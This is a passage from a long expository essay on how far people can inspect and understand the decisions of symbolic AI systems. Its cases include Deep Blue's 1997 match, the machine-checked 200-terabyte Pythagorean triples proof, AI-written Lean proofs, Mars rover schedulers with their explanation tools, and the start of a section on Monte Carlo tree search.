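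Corbit's result weakens the argument that no computer could have found the bishop move. At its average speed, Deep Blue would have needed less than four minutes to examine that many positions, though the comparison is rough because programs prune and count differently. But when a chess enthusiast gave the position before move 36 to two commercial programs, neither chose Deep Blue's pawn exchange. Deep Shredder ranked it second and Fritz fourth. Because all these tests used other programs, they can't show what happened in the room in 1997.

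The logs can't fully settle that either. IBM built and operated the machine and published the logs, so anyone who suspected IBM of cheating had little reason to trust them, and outsiders couldn't repeat the search without Deep Blue. Still, the allegation rested mainly on the quality of two moves, and no evidence of intervention has emerged. The end of the game is also evidence against an expert helper. On move 44, Deep Blue moved its king to the wrong square, which would have let Kasparov draw by perpetual check. He missed this and resigned, and his friends told him the next morning. In 2016 Kasparov said that research for a book had increased his respect for the Deep Blue team and lowered his opinion of both his own play and the machine's.

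### The strange move in game 1

One of Deep Blue's moves in the match may have had no chess reason. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, a page of the Chess Programming Wiki, records that in the first game Deep Blue moved a rook to d1 on its 44th turn and resigned after Kasparov's next move. Later accounts attribute the rook move to a bug, saying that the program could not choose a move and used a fail-safe instead.

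The best-known version is in Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), which draws on an interview with Campbell. Silver adds that Kasparov took the move as a sign that the machine had seen unusually far ahead, and that this helped unsettle him in the second game. The account of the bug is more reliable, because Campbell was in a position to know about it, though he was speaking many years later. We can only guess how much the move affected Kasparov's play the next day, since that depends on his state of mind.

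If the story is true, Kasparov gave Deep Blue too much credit, which was the opposite of the mistake people usually made. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report on the match, notes that some commentators, spectators and journalists tended to praise Kasparov's play and find fault with the machine's. In both cases people saw only the moves and inferred the reasons from what they already believed about the player. The operators at the Hoogovens steel mill had similar difficulty telling good control from a malfunction. Unlike Kasparov, Deep Blue's engineers could look for a bug in the code.

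### What a grandmaster could inspect

A defender of the white-box view could reply that Deep Blue was transparent in the ways that matter, because people could read every rule, repeat every run and break every evaluation into its terms.

The last of these is the strongest point. Suppose one line ends in a position worth 0.8 pawns and another in a position worth 0.5. The engineers could list the features that account for the difference, perhaps an exposed king or a badly placed rook, and a grandmaster could object that the program overvalued one of them. IBM's team worked with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin on this sort of problem. A neural network has no comparable list, so *Public Constitutional AI* is right about the contrast with AlphaGo on this point. But the list explains only how the two positions were scored, not why the search arrived at those two out of billions.

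A simple alpha-beta program on one processor will search the same tree every time if it stops at the same depth. In a search spread over hundreds of chips, small differences in timing can change which result arrives first, and therefore which lines the program prunes, so a second run may differ in its details and occasionally choose a different move. Even an exact repetition would not make the search easier to inspect, because it would produce the same unreadable tree.

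Reading the rules can help people find errors. Marsland describes one called the *horizon effect*, in a position where Black is bound to lose the queen to a bishop. Black can delay the loss by pushing four pawns, one at a time, into the bishop's path. The four pushes and four captures use up a search of depth eight, so the program scores the position as if the queen were safe. A chess player who continues the line for another move or two will see that it isn't, and can easily explain the mistake, because the program simply stops at a fixed depth and ignores what comes after. Knowing the cause did not fully solve the problem. In 1986 Marsland still found the effect in all chess programs, though less often in those that examined unsettled positions more carefully before scoring them.

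A person with a working copy of such a program can also investigate why it rejected a move, much as with an endgame table, by playing the move and following the program's replies until the drawback is clear. Chess players often study this way. The method works well when the drawback is a piece lost a few moves later. It takes much longer if the drawback is a slight loss of control over the position, as it seems to have been in game 2, because White has many reasonable ways to continue and each needs an answer.

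This kind of questioning probably makes the step-by-step claim sound plausible. But the grandmaster chooses which alternatives to test and decides when an answer is good enough, and every answer depends on a new search that may be as large as the original. Deep Blue was small by Søgaard's measure of size. It had only a few thousand adjustable values, and the engineers knew what each one meant.

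## The 200-terabyte proof: checked by machine, read by no one

Deep Blue's logs left out nearly all the positions it had searched, so nobody could check its reasoning afterwards. Some search programs record every step in a form that a second program can check. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) used one to settle a question about whole numbers that had been open for more than two decades. The record of the search came to almost 200 terabytes. Computers have checked all of it, but it is far too long for anyone to read.

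### Colouring the numbers

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for an answer to whether the whole numbers can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Up to 10 this is easy, because there are only two triples, 3-4-5 and 6-8-10, and colouring 3 and 6 red and everything else blue gives both triples two colours. It gets harder as the range grows because the triples overlap. For example, 12 belongs to four of them.

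Heule and colleagues found that a suitable colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but none exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. A computer can check a colouring that works up to 7,824 in a second. Confirming that none works up to 7,825 is much harder because it requires ruling out all $2^{7825}$ colourings, a number with 2,356 digits.

The researchers used a SAT solver, a program that either finds a way to make a logical formula true or shows that there is none. Their formula has a variable $x_i$ for each number $i$, which is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each triple contributes two conditions, called clauses:

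$$(x_3 \lor x_4 \lor x_5)\ \land\ (\lnot x_3 \lor \lnot x_4 \lor \lnot x_5)$$

The clause on the left requires at least one of the three numbers to be red, and the clause on the right requires at least one to be blue. For the numbers 1 to 7,825, there are 18,944 clauses, two for each of 9,472 triples, and a 19-line program generates them all. The formula is entirely symbolic, and a schoolchild could learn what it means.

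### Splitting and learning

A solver guesses some colours and works out what follows from them. Suppose it has coloured 7, 9, 12, 16 and 24 red:

| Triple | Colours so far | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 12, 15 | 9 and 12 are red | 15 must be blue |
| 12, 16, 20 | 12 and 16 are red | 20 must be blue |
| 15, 20, 25 | 15 and 20 are blue | 25 must be red |
| 7, 24, 25 | 7 and 24 are red | 25 must be blue |

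The number 25 cannot be both colours, so the five guesses cannot all be right. The solver adds this as a new clause, $(\lnot x_7 \lor \lnot x_9 \lor \lnot x_{12} \lor \lnot x_{16} \lor \lnot x_{24})$, and never tries that combination again. It can use the new clause to derive others.

Learning of this kind works well only when a contradiction is a few steps away. Heule and colleagues therefore had another program first split the problem into a million cases, each fixing the colours of 12 to 49 numbers. That program chose which number to split on by trying out colours and measuring how tightly each choice constrained the rest. It then split every case again, producing billions of smaller ones for the solver. The researchers also coloured the number 2,520 red from the start. This loses nothing, because swapping the two colours throughout turns any valid colouring into another.

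The computation took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processor cores. The researchers had first estimated 300,000 hours. They reduced this by hand-tuning some constants, which they call "magic", in the formula that chose where to split. Part of the search therefore depended on numbers nobody had explained, but this is not a worry because the result does not rest on trusting the search.

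### How a program checks the proof

The solver also writes a proof, so the result does not rest on the search. The proof lists the clauses the solver has learned, ending with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. To check a line, a separate program assumes that the new clause is false and follows the consequences until it reaches a contradiction. For the clause in the example, it would colour all five numbers red and go through the four rows of the table. The check does not depend on why the solver tried those numbers.

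Some lines add a clause that does not follow from the earlier ones but cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable, and the checker has a special test for these. The researchers needed these clauses to justify colouring the number 2,520 red. Other lines delete clauses to save memory. A bad deletion can make the checker reject a correct proof but not accept a wrong one, because removing clauses never makes a formula harder to satisfy.

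A checker can only verify a proof about the formula it receives. Somebody still has to confirm that the formula expresses the problem about triples, which here means reading the 19 lines of code. The proof must also show that the million cases cover every colouring, and Heule and colleagues had a solver prove that separately.

Checking the proof took about 16,000 processor hours. The proof was too large to share, even when compressed to 14 terabytes, so the researchers published a 68-gigabyte file that lists the cases, which anyone can use to regenerate the proof in 13,000 processor hours. At Michie and Johnston's rate of 18 discriminations a second, counting each character as one discrimination, a person would need about 350,000 years to read the uncompressed proof.

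### Why 7,825?

People inspect a proof to find out whether the answer is right and why. This proof does very well at showing that the answer is right, but Heule and colleagues write that solver proofs are, to a human, "a giant heap of random information". Each line has a clear meaning, such as that 7, 9, 12, 16 and 24 cannot all be red. But the only thing these numbers have in common is that making them all red leads to a contradiction, and mathematicians have no concept for that.

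The researchers did find a partial reason. Once 2,520 is red, all valid colourings of the numbers up to 7,824 agree on the colours of 2,304 numbers. In every one of them 5,180 and 5,865 are red, while 625 and 7,800 are blue. Now

$$5180^2+5865^2=7825^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 625^2+7800^2=7825^2,$$

so 7,825 must be blue because of the first sum and red because of the second. Anyone with a pocket calculator can check this, and it does answer the question of why the colouring fails at 7,825 in particular. It leaves open why those four numbers must have those colours. For that, the only known answer was more computation.

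### Shortening the reasoning

Solvers learn many useless clauses, and *proof trimming* removes them. A trimming program starts from the final contradiction and marks the clauses that produced it, then the clauses that produced those, and so on back to the original formula. It then deletes the unmarked clauses. The result is still a complete proof, but trimming cannot replace a clumsy argument with a better one.

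A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* is a set of the problem's conditions that conflict, but would stop conflicting if any one of them were removed. The numbers up to 25 contain eight triples, which give sixteen clauses. If 7, 9, 12, 16 and 24 are red, these clauses conflict, and a program can look for the source by removing one clause at a time and testing whether the rest still conflict. It can remove both clauses for 3-4-5, 6-8-10, 5-12-13 and 8-15-17, and one of the two clauses for each triple in the table, which leaves four. Removing any of these four makes a colouring possible. Without the clause for 12-16-20, for example, 20 can be red, and 25 can then be blue.

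A problem can contain several minimal sets of different sizes, so dropping clauses one at a time may lead to a large one rather than the smallest. Engineers can use these sets to find which requirements conflict, and planning programs can use them to explain why no plan exists.

Even a minimal set can be hard to follow all at once. A *step-wise explanation* orders the deductions so that each needs only a few conditions and some facts the reader already has. The table above is a step-wise explanation with one triple per row. For a puzzle such as a sudoku, at every stage a program can look for the next deduction that uses the fewest rules. Hard puzzles sometimes have no easy next step, so the program has to assume a value and show that it leads to a contradiction, which is a small proof inside the explanation.

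Before starting the search, Heule and colleagues removed every triple containing a number that appeared in no other triple, since that number can always take whichever colour is needed. Repeating this until no such triples were left cut the 18,944 clauses to 14,672, a reduction of 23 per cent. Pruning can save more in proofs for Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that pruning shortened from about 500,000 lines to 200,000, which is still a lot to read. The 68-gigabyte file is nearly 3,000 times smaller than the triples proof, but only because it leaves out the reasoning.

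### How hard is it to find a short reason?

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues studied this question for programs that answer yes or no. A *sufficient reason* is a set of facts about the input that guarantees the answer whatever the other facts are. In their example, a journal's software rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and nothing else about the paper could have changed the decision.

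Anyone can list the tests on the path that led to a decision tree's answer, but the list may include more than is needed to explain that answer. Suppose a tree tests A, then tests B on both branches, and outputs yes exactly when B is true. The path includes both A and B, though B alone determines the answer. In a big tree, redundancies like this can be spread over many branches.

Barceló and colleagues compared decision trees with two kinds of neural network. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. A multilayer network uses the results of many such sums as inputs to further sums. In the table, "fast" means the time grows as a polynomial in the size of the model. No fast method is known for the entries marked "hard", and most computer scientists believe none exists.

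| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these facts a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ facts? | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast | Harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete) |
| Can changing at most $k$ facts change the answer? | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| How many inputs that fit a partial description get a yes? | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

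Decision trees beat multilayer networks in every row, which gives some mathematical support to the usual view that trees are easier to interpret. The row about the smallest reason is less favourable to symbolic AI, because a perceptron, which is just a list of weights, beats a tree made of readable questions. To find a perceptron's smallest reason, a program ranks the facts by how strongly each one pushes towards the answer and takes them from the top until they are enough, but a tree has no such ranking. Plaat and colleagues had a similar difficulty finding the shortest justification of a chess move.

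These are worst-case results, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure captures what people find understandable. The problem is sometimes manageable in practice. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) computed smallest reasons for trees that recognise a handwritten digit 1. A program can also find a reason from which no more facts can be dropped. This is easy for a tree, because the program can remove facts one at a time and quickly check whether the rest still suffice, but the result may be larger than the smallest reason.

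### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. Hales, who proved Kepler's conjecture about stacking spheres, says that the formal version took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026, AI systems made this much faster. Anthropic announced in September that its system had produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

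That theorem already had a proof that experts could read. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 groups of related results and came from an attempt at roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. The company supplied Lean proofs for many of the results and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten. It soon withdrew three manuscripts. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three had a Lean proof.

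A Lean proof does not make the accompanying manuscript readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

It also doesn't guarantee that the manuscript describes the proof the computer checked. In September, OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge compared the two and found they did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, people who studied the paper to learn why the checked proof works were reading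 an explanation of a different proof, though the paper may also be correct.

The largest case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and had run the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. One checker took about three minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

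Alpöge did not claim to understand all of it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

### Does an unreadable proof explain anything?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. On their view, a file that only a computer can follow is not a proof. Their objection isn't about reliability, since they admit that human proofs have gaps and small mistakes.

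Several mathematicians had taken similar positions before Alpöge's announcement, in interviews about a hypothetical Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that nobody could understand. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises their answers. Jordan Ellenberg would not count 20 billion tokens of unread Lean as a proof for himself. Alex Kontorovich said that he does mathematics in order to understand, and that a proof serves to test his understanding rather than provide it. Terence Tao pointed to the theorem that four colours are enough for any map, which mathematicians proved by using a computer to check a huge number of cases. In his view, they still have no conceptually clear proof.

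Others in the same interviews put more weight on knowing that the answer is right. Ken Ono noted that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann Hypothesis, so a proof would settle that assumption for all of them at once. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, would call a well-checked proof a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, and he expects researchers to study it piece by piece.

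The history of Hales's own proof supports the people who want machines to do the checking. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees at a leading journal worked on the proof for years but could not certify that all of it was correct, so he turned to a computer to check it.

Much of the argument is about who gets to use the word "proof". Hardly anyone claims that a successful check provides understanding, so it is more useful to ask whether a person could extract an explanation from the file with enough work. Daniel Litt, another interviewee, distinguished badly explained proofs from proofs too complex for anyone to read in a lifetime.

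Some AI proofs have turned out to be explainable. OpenAI reports that after a model disproved, in May 2026, a conjecture of Paul Erdős's about distances between points, outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a draft guide to the Riemann proof's methods by 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The triples proof may be different. Heule and colleagues did not know whether their result has a proof that people could read, or whether its enormous list of cases is the best there is.

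## Mars rover planning: explaining plans to their operators

Mars rover operators have to approve the next day's plan within hours, and one of them has to defend it to colleagues. Two NASA missions used symbolic planning programs for part of the planning. Operators could check that a plan was safe but might still not know why the program had left something out.

### A three-activity day

A classical planner works from a human-written *model* of the task. The model lists the facts that hold at the start, the goals, and the available actions. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before it can begin, and *effects*, which it makes true. The planner searches for a series of actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goals hold. For a real machine, the plan must also respect constraints such as deadlines and energy limits.

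Suppose a rover starts its day beside a rock with its battery at 80 per cent, and the charge must never fall below 40 per cent. The scientists have requested three activities.

| Priority | Activity | Preconditions | Effect | Duration | Charge used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse the rock | The rover is at the rock and its arm is warm | The rock is analysed | 1 hour | 10 points, plus heating: 15 points for a start before 11:00, 5 points later |
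| 2 | Drive | The rover is at the rock | The rover is at the next site and no longer at the rock | 2 hours | 15 points |
| 3 | Photograph the view | The rover is at the next site | The photograph is taken | 1 hour | 10 points |

Heating the arm costs more in the morning because the arm is colder. The analysis can start at any time from 9:00 to 13:00, but if the rover does it at all, it must do so before driving away from the rock. (To keep the sums simple, the battery doesn't recharge during the day.)

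The scheduler on NASA's Perseverance rover takes activities in order of priority, usually gives each the earliest time that works, and never moves it afterwards. On this problem, such a program would do the following:

1. Place the analysis at 9:00, which lowers the battery to 55 per cent.
2. Place the drive at 10:00, which lowers it to 40 per cent.
3. Try the photograph, find that it would lower the battery to 30 per cent, and leave it out.

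Anyone can confirm that the two-entry schedule is valid, because the preconditions hold and the charge never drops below the limit. But neither entry concerns the photograph. The explanation "There was not enough energy" is true but misleading, because all three activities fit if the analysis starts at 11:00. The battery then falls to 65 per cent after the analysis, 50 after the drive, and exactly 40 after the photograph.

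An operator could be missing several kinds of information. At a 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, a group of planning researchers distinguished between explanations of the plan, the model and the algorithm, according to *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making* by Baier, Keane and colleagues.

| What is opaque | The operator's question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Why is there no photograph? | After the other two activities, it would take the battery below 40 per cent. |
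| The model | Why does a one-hour analysis use 25 points? | Heating the arm on a cold morning takes 15 of them. |
| The algorithm | Why didn't the program start the analysis at 11:00? | It chose the earliest time and never went back. |

### Spirit and Opportunity

In January 2004, NASA landed two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on opposite sides of Mars. Each needed a new plan for every sol, or Martian day. The scientists requested more observations than a rover could make, so that none of its time or energy would be wasted. An operator called the Tactical Activity Planner used a program called MAPGEN to turn the requests into a plan, then presented it at a meeting where scientists and engineers criticised it.

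MAPGEN could build the entire plan by itself. Its developers, Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, report in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* that the resulting plans included nearly as many observations as possible, yet operators rarely used this function. The plans had no intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the meeting. Operators preferred to select a few observations, let the program fit them in, look at the result and then add more.

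Repeating this led to a plan similar to the automatic one. The finished plan was therefore probably not too complicated to understand, at least for an operator who had watched it being built. Opacity wasn't the only reason to avoid the automatic function, which also ignored preferences missing from the model, such as which observations the scientists would least mind losing. Bresina and colleagues give no figures showing which reason mattered more.

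When an activity would not fit, the program explained why by displaying a minimal set of conflicting constraints, like the minimal sets of clauses in the previous section. Operators found these sets useful when editing the constraints for a day's observations. During planning, only the developers looked at them, to debug the program, because one set could contain hundreds of constraints.

Some of this length came from the model. A single activity on the operator's screen could stand for many smaller ones, and a conflict could involve all of them. The search added more. For example, the arm must not move while the rover is driving, so the planner had to put the arm's work either before or after the drive. A later conflict might involve a long chain of these choices, each easy to read but possibly made only because the planner had to pick some order.

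Bresina and colleagues were working on ways to shorten the sets of constraints by merging small activities and skipping constraints that operators already knew. On examples from the mission, this typically made a set about ten times shorter, so one with several hundred constraints would still have dozens. A summary could itself confuse operators, so they proposed letting operators expand any part of it. They call the need for better explanations, especially of why the planner could *not* do something, the "clearest lesson" of their observations.

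### Crosscheck

The Perseverance rover landed in February 2021. Its operators use a scheduler on Earth called Copilot, which follows the same basic method as the rover's own scheduler. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) explains that this method never goes back to change an earlier choice because the rover's processor is old and slow. The scheduler gets only part of that processor, so it runs several thousand times slower than on a typical laptop. Copilot runs on faster computers, but a more sophisticated method on Earth would not have prepared the operators for what the rover would do.

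Both schedulers also add activities that nobody requested. They schedule when the rover wakes and sleeps and when it heats its arm, wheels and instruments. They can include an activity only if the heating it needs also fits in the schedule.

Agrawal and colleagues built a tool called Crosscheck to show operators what Copilot did. It displays the schedule after every step, including the activities already placed, those still waiting, those that failed and the energy used so far. A note on each failed activity gives the cause.

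To find the cause, Crosscheck first looks for the earliest step at which the activity stops fitting. Suppose the activity is sixteenth in order of priority. Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with only the first half of the list and tries to add the activity. If the activity fits, the problem arises later in the list, and if not, earlier. Crosscheck keeps halving the range, so it needs about four runs instead of trying every step. Some activities depend on another that may not be in the trial schedule yet. Crosscheck ignores such a requirement until the trial includes every higher-priority activity that could meet it, because otherwise it would find a failure too early.

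Crosscheck then identifies which constraints clash at that step by working out the times each one allows. It checks the constraints one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, and stops when it finds a combination with no time in common. For example, if a photograph has to follow a drive that ends at noon, but the light is good only until 11:30, the two constraints can't both be met, though either could be met alone. The operator can then accept worse light or arrange for the drive to end earlier.

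With realistic plans, Crosscheck never needed a set of more than three constraints, compared with the hundreds in MAPGEN. This comparison somewhat overstates Crosscheck's advantage, because Crosscheck treats the times of earlier activities as fixed and counts all constraints of one type as one, while a conflict in MAPGEN could also include the reasons for those earlier times. Crosscheck's answers can be this short because Copilot uses a simple method that never moves an activity after placing it.

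Energy shortages need a different explanation, because often no single activity causes them. Crosscheck lists everything that has used energy up to a chosen time, with the largest amounts first. In one example from Agrawal and colleagues, heating for the wheels, arm and camera mast accounts for 96 per cent of the energy on the list. In the three-activity schedule, the list would show that heating the arm uses as much charge as the drive, and an operator might then consider starting the analysis later. The 2020 version of Crosscheck did not suggest such changes. Its list could also include energy used before the battery was last full, which has no effect on a later shortage.

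Before the landing, the developers tested Crosscheck with its intended users every week. In most cases, the users could tell from the notes alone what to change. They also needed some knowledge of how Copilot works, particularly that it schedules in order of priority. People without a scheduling background found terms such as "valid intervals" unfamiliar. The feedback was informal and went to the people who built the tool, and they did not compare planning with and without Crosscheck.

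### What happened on Mars

By March 2021, Copilot was scheduling the rover's sleep and heating every day, and Crosscheck was part of the same ground system, according to *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau et al., 2021). *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich et al., 2025) still includes Crosscheck among the mission's tools and describes it as the way to see why an activity could not be scheduled. Neither paper measures how often operators consult Crosscheck or how much time it saves them.

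The scheduler on the rover itself took control in October 2023. It can start an activity early if the previous one finishes early, and it recalculates the schedule during the day. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 it had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols, and no fault had forced the mission back to its old system of fixed start times. This is good evidence that the system works and that operators accept it, but they could accept it without understanding it.

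*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that experienced operators expected the rover to save energy by heating its parts at a sensible time, and could be surprised by how "dumb" it was. About nine times out of ten, the rover starts an activity as early as the operators have allowed, even when this wastes energy. The mission taught operators to expect this, and its engineers wrote ground software that adjusts the permitted times to save power. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes over ten hours of training material and more than 150 participants. For about six months, the operations team also had a specialist in the new scheduler, who helped prepare plans and interpret what the rover had done.

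A rule such as "it will almost always start early" lets an operator predict the schedule without following any calculation. The models of heat and power were harder to deal with. Engineers had built workarounds for the rover's heating into the onboard software, where operators could not see them. As a result, Hazelrig and colleagues write, the rover seemed at times to disobey the laws of physics. The mission was also using three models of the rover's power, which nobody had reconciled by March 2025. The scheduler looked like a "magic black box" when all went well, but unfamiliar faults could make experienced operators less confident.

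Waldram counts 25 incident reports connected with the new system, out of 159 for the whole mission in the same period. Six involved activities that failed, and differences between the power models contributed to some of the problems. Crosscheck was of limited help with these problems because it explains the schedule made on Earth, and the rover may produce a different one based on its actual temperatures and battery charge.

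### Asking for the alternative

Crosscheck was made for a particular scheduler. Other researchers have looked for explanations that would work with any planner, and many start from the contrastive question, "why this and not that?" Maria Fox, Derek Long and Daniele Magazzeni drew attention to "why" questions about plans in 2017. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues tested whether people ask them. They showed 15 participants videos of plans from three settings. Of the 168 questions the participants asked, 157 began with "why", six with "what" and five with "how".

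| What the participants asked | Questions |
|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | 75 |
| Why this action at this point instead of another? | 35 |
| Why is this action not in the plan? | 17 |
| Why this order or this time? | 24 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

Only a tenth of the questions were about missing actions, which Bresina and colleagues considered especially important to explain. Rover operators start from a list of requested activities, so they already know why most of them are in the plan. The participants, by contrast, were looking at actions that a planner had selected. The study is small, and people who have just watched a plan on video will naturally ask about the plan. It can't show that people who used the planner every day at work would have no questions about the algorithm.

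Krarup and colleagues answer a contrastive question by turning it into a constraint, adding it to the model and running the planner again. The explanation compares the new plan with the original. In the rover example, an operator might ask why the analysis doesn't start at 11:00 or later. With this later start required, even the simple scheduler fits in all three activities. The new plan adds a photograph but ends the drive at 14:00 instead of noon.

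The operator can then ask for both the photograph and a drive that ends by noon. The analysis would have to start at 9:00, when heating the arm takes a lot of energy, and the battery would end at 30 per cent. The rover can meet both demands only by skipping the analysis. Krarup and colleagues intend explanation to be this kind of conversation, in which a person keeps adding constraints until satisfied with the plan or the reasons for it. They report that a second user study showed benefits from the method.

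A new plan proves that the alternative is possible. Failure to find one proves the alternative impossible only if the planner has examined every possibility. The rover's scheduler can miss plans that exist, as it did when it failed to find room for the photograph in the original problem.

### Correcting the operator's model

Sometimes a plan looks wrong because the person reading it misunderstands the task. *Model reconciliation*, a method developed by Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan, Subbarao Kambhampati and others, compares the planner's model of the task with the person's. It searches for the smallest correction to the person's model that makes the plan the best choice under the corrected model.

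Suppose the scientists insist on an analysis before 11:00, so that the best schedule leaves out the photograph. An operator doesn't understand why, because she believes that heating the arm uses 5 points at any hour and the photograph uses 8, so all three activities would leave the battery at 42 per cent. She is wrong about both numbers. Correcting only the photograph to 10 points would still leave 40 per cent, which doesn't explain why it was left out. Correcting only the heating to 15 points would leave 32 per cent, which is too low for the photograph to fit. A program would therefore correct only her figure for the heating.

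Model reconciliation keeps explanations short, but the program needs a description of what the operator believes. Krarup and colleagues instead assume that the person and the planner largely agree on the actions, objects and goals, and let the person's questions reveal where their preferences differ. To use model reconciliation on the Perseverance mission, someone would also have had to settle first which of the three power models was correct.

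### Goals that cannot all be met

Another approach is to consider many possible plans at once. Rebecca Eifler and colleagues have worked on explanations that identify which goals conflict, so that a person who asks for one learns what they would have to give up for it. In the rover example, the goals might be to analyse the rock, to finish the drive by noon and to take the photograph. The rover can achieve any two of these goals but not all three. If an operator asks why the plan has no photograph, the explanation is that the rover can take one only by giving up either the analysis or the noon finish.

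According to Bresina and colleagues, MAPGEN's users would have found it useful to ask what they must remove from the plan to let the rover drive further, and which parts of a panorama would fit if the whole did not. Showing which goals conflict answers such questions for every possible plan, while showing an alternative plan gives only one example. Finding the conflicts can take a lot of computation because the number of combinations doubles with each goal. Twenty goals have more than a million combinations, though a program can skip many of them because adding a goal to an impossible combination never makes it possible.

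### Justifying a plan without describing the search

All of these methods justify a plan without revealing how the program found it. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method, which works with any planner and therefore cannot directly answer questions about the planning process. For example, "Every schedule with a photograph gives up something else you wanted" may be true even if the program never considered a photograph. It is a fact about the task, so it does not meet the standard of faithfulness, which requires an explanation to report what produced the decision.

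For someone who only has to accept or reject the plan, the fact about the task may be more useful. Similarly, the triples proof was convincing because nobody had to trust the search that produced it. People's interest in the algorithm may also fade. Krarup and colleagues mention a drilling automation project in which users at first asked mostly general questions, to check that the planner's model was right. Once they trusted it, they were more likely to ask about particular actions.

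This defence is strongest when the plan is the best one the model allows, which the original rover schedule was not. An operator who knew every detail of the battery and the heating would find the missing photograph more puzzling, because she could see that an 11:00 start would make room for it. No correction to her model could justify the schedule. The photograph was left out because the program placed the analysis first, as early as it could, and never moved it. Likewise, MAPGEN's arbitrary choices between "arm first" and "drive first" can be explained only by describing what the planner did, since the model contains no reason to prefer one order.

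Perseverance's operators could learn the algorithm because it is simple. It makes one attempt per activity, in a fixed order, so Crosscheck can show every step on a screen. A planner that tries thousands of arrangements and abandons most of them would leave a record more like Deep Blue's. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 overview of the field by Baier, Keane and colleagues, found that attempts to display a planner's decision process are still rare. It also notes that some plans have hundreds or thousands of steps, so it is difficult even to tell a person what the plan is.

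## Monte Carlo tree search: decisions that rest on samples

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) simulates thousands of partly random futures and prefers the action with the best average result. Its choices therefore lack the kind of definite reason behind the Perseverance scheduler's omission of a photograph, which would recur on the same inputs. The basic version of MCTS has no neural network, and every state in its tree is symbolic, such as a board position, so it is a good case for studying how sampling alone affects a person's ability to inspect a decision.

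Much of the early success of MCTS was in the game of Go. Alpha-beta search works well in chess because people can write a good evaluation function for chess positions. Nobody had a good one for Go, which also has far more moves per position. MCTS can work without one, using only the rules of the game. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) described the best-known version of MCTS, UCT (short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees"). By 2008 a program based on UCT was playing at master level on a small 9×9 board.

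### The four steps

Each iteration of the search adds one position to the tree:

1. **Selection.** Start at the present position and follow moves that are already in the tree, choosing each one by a formula, until you reach a position with an untried move.
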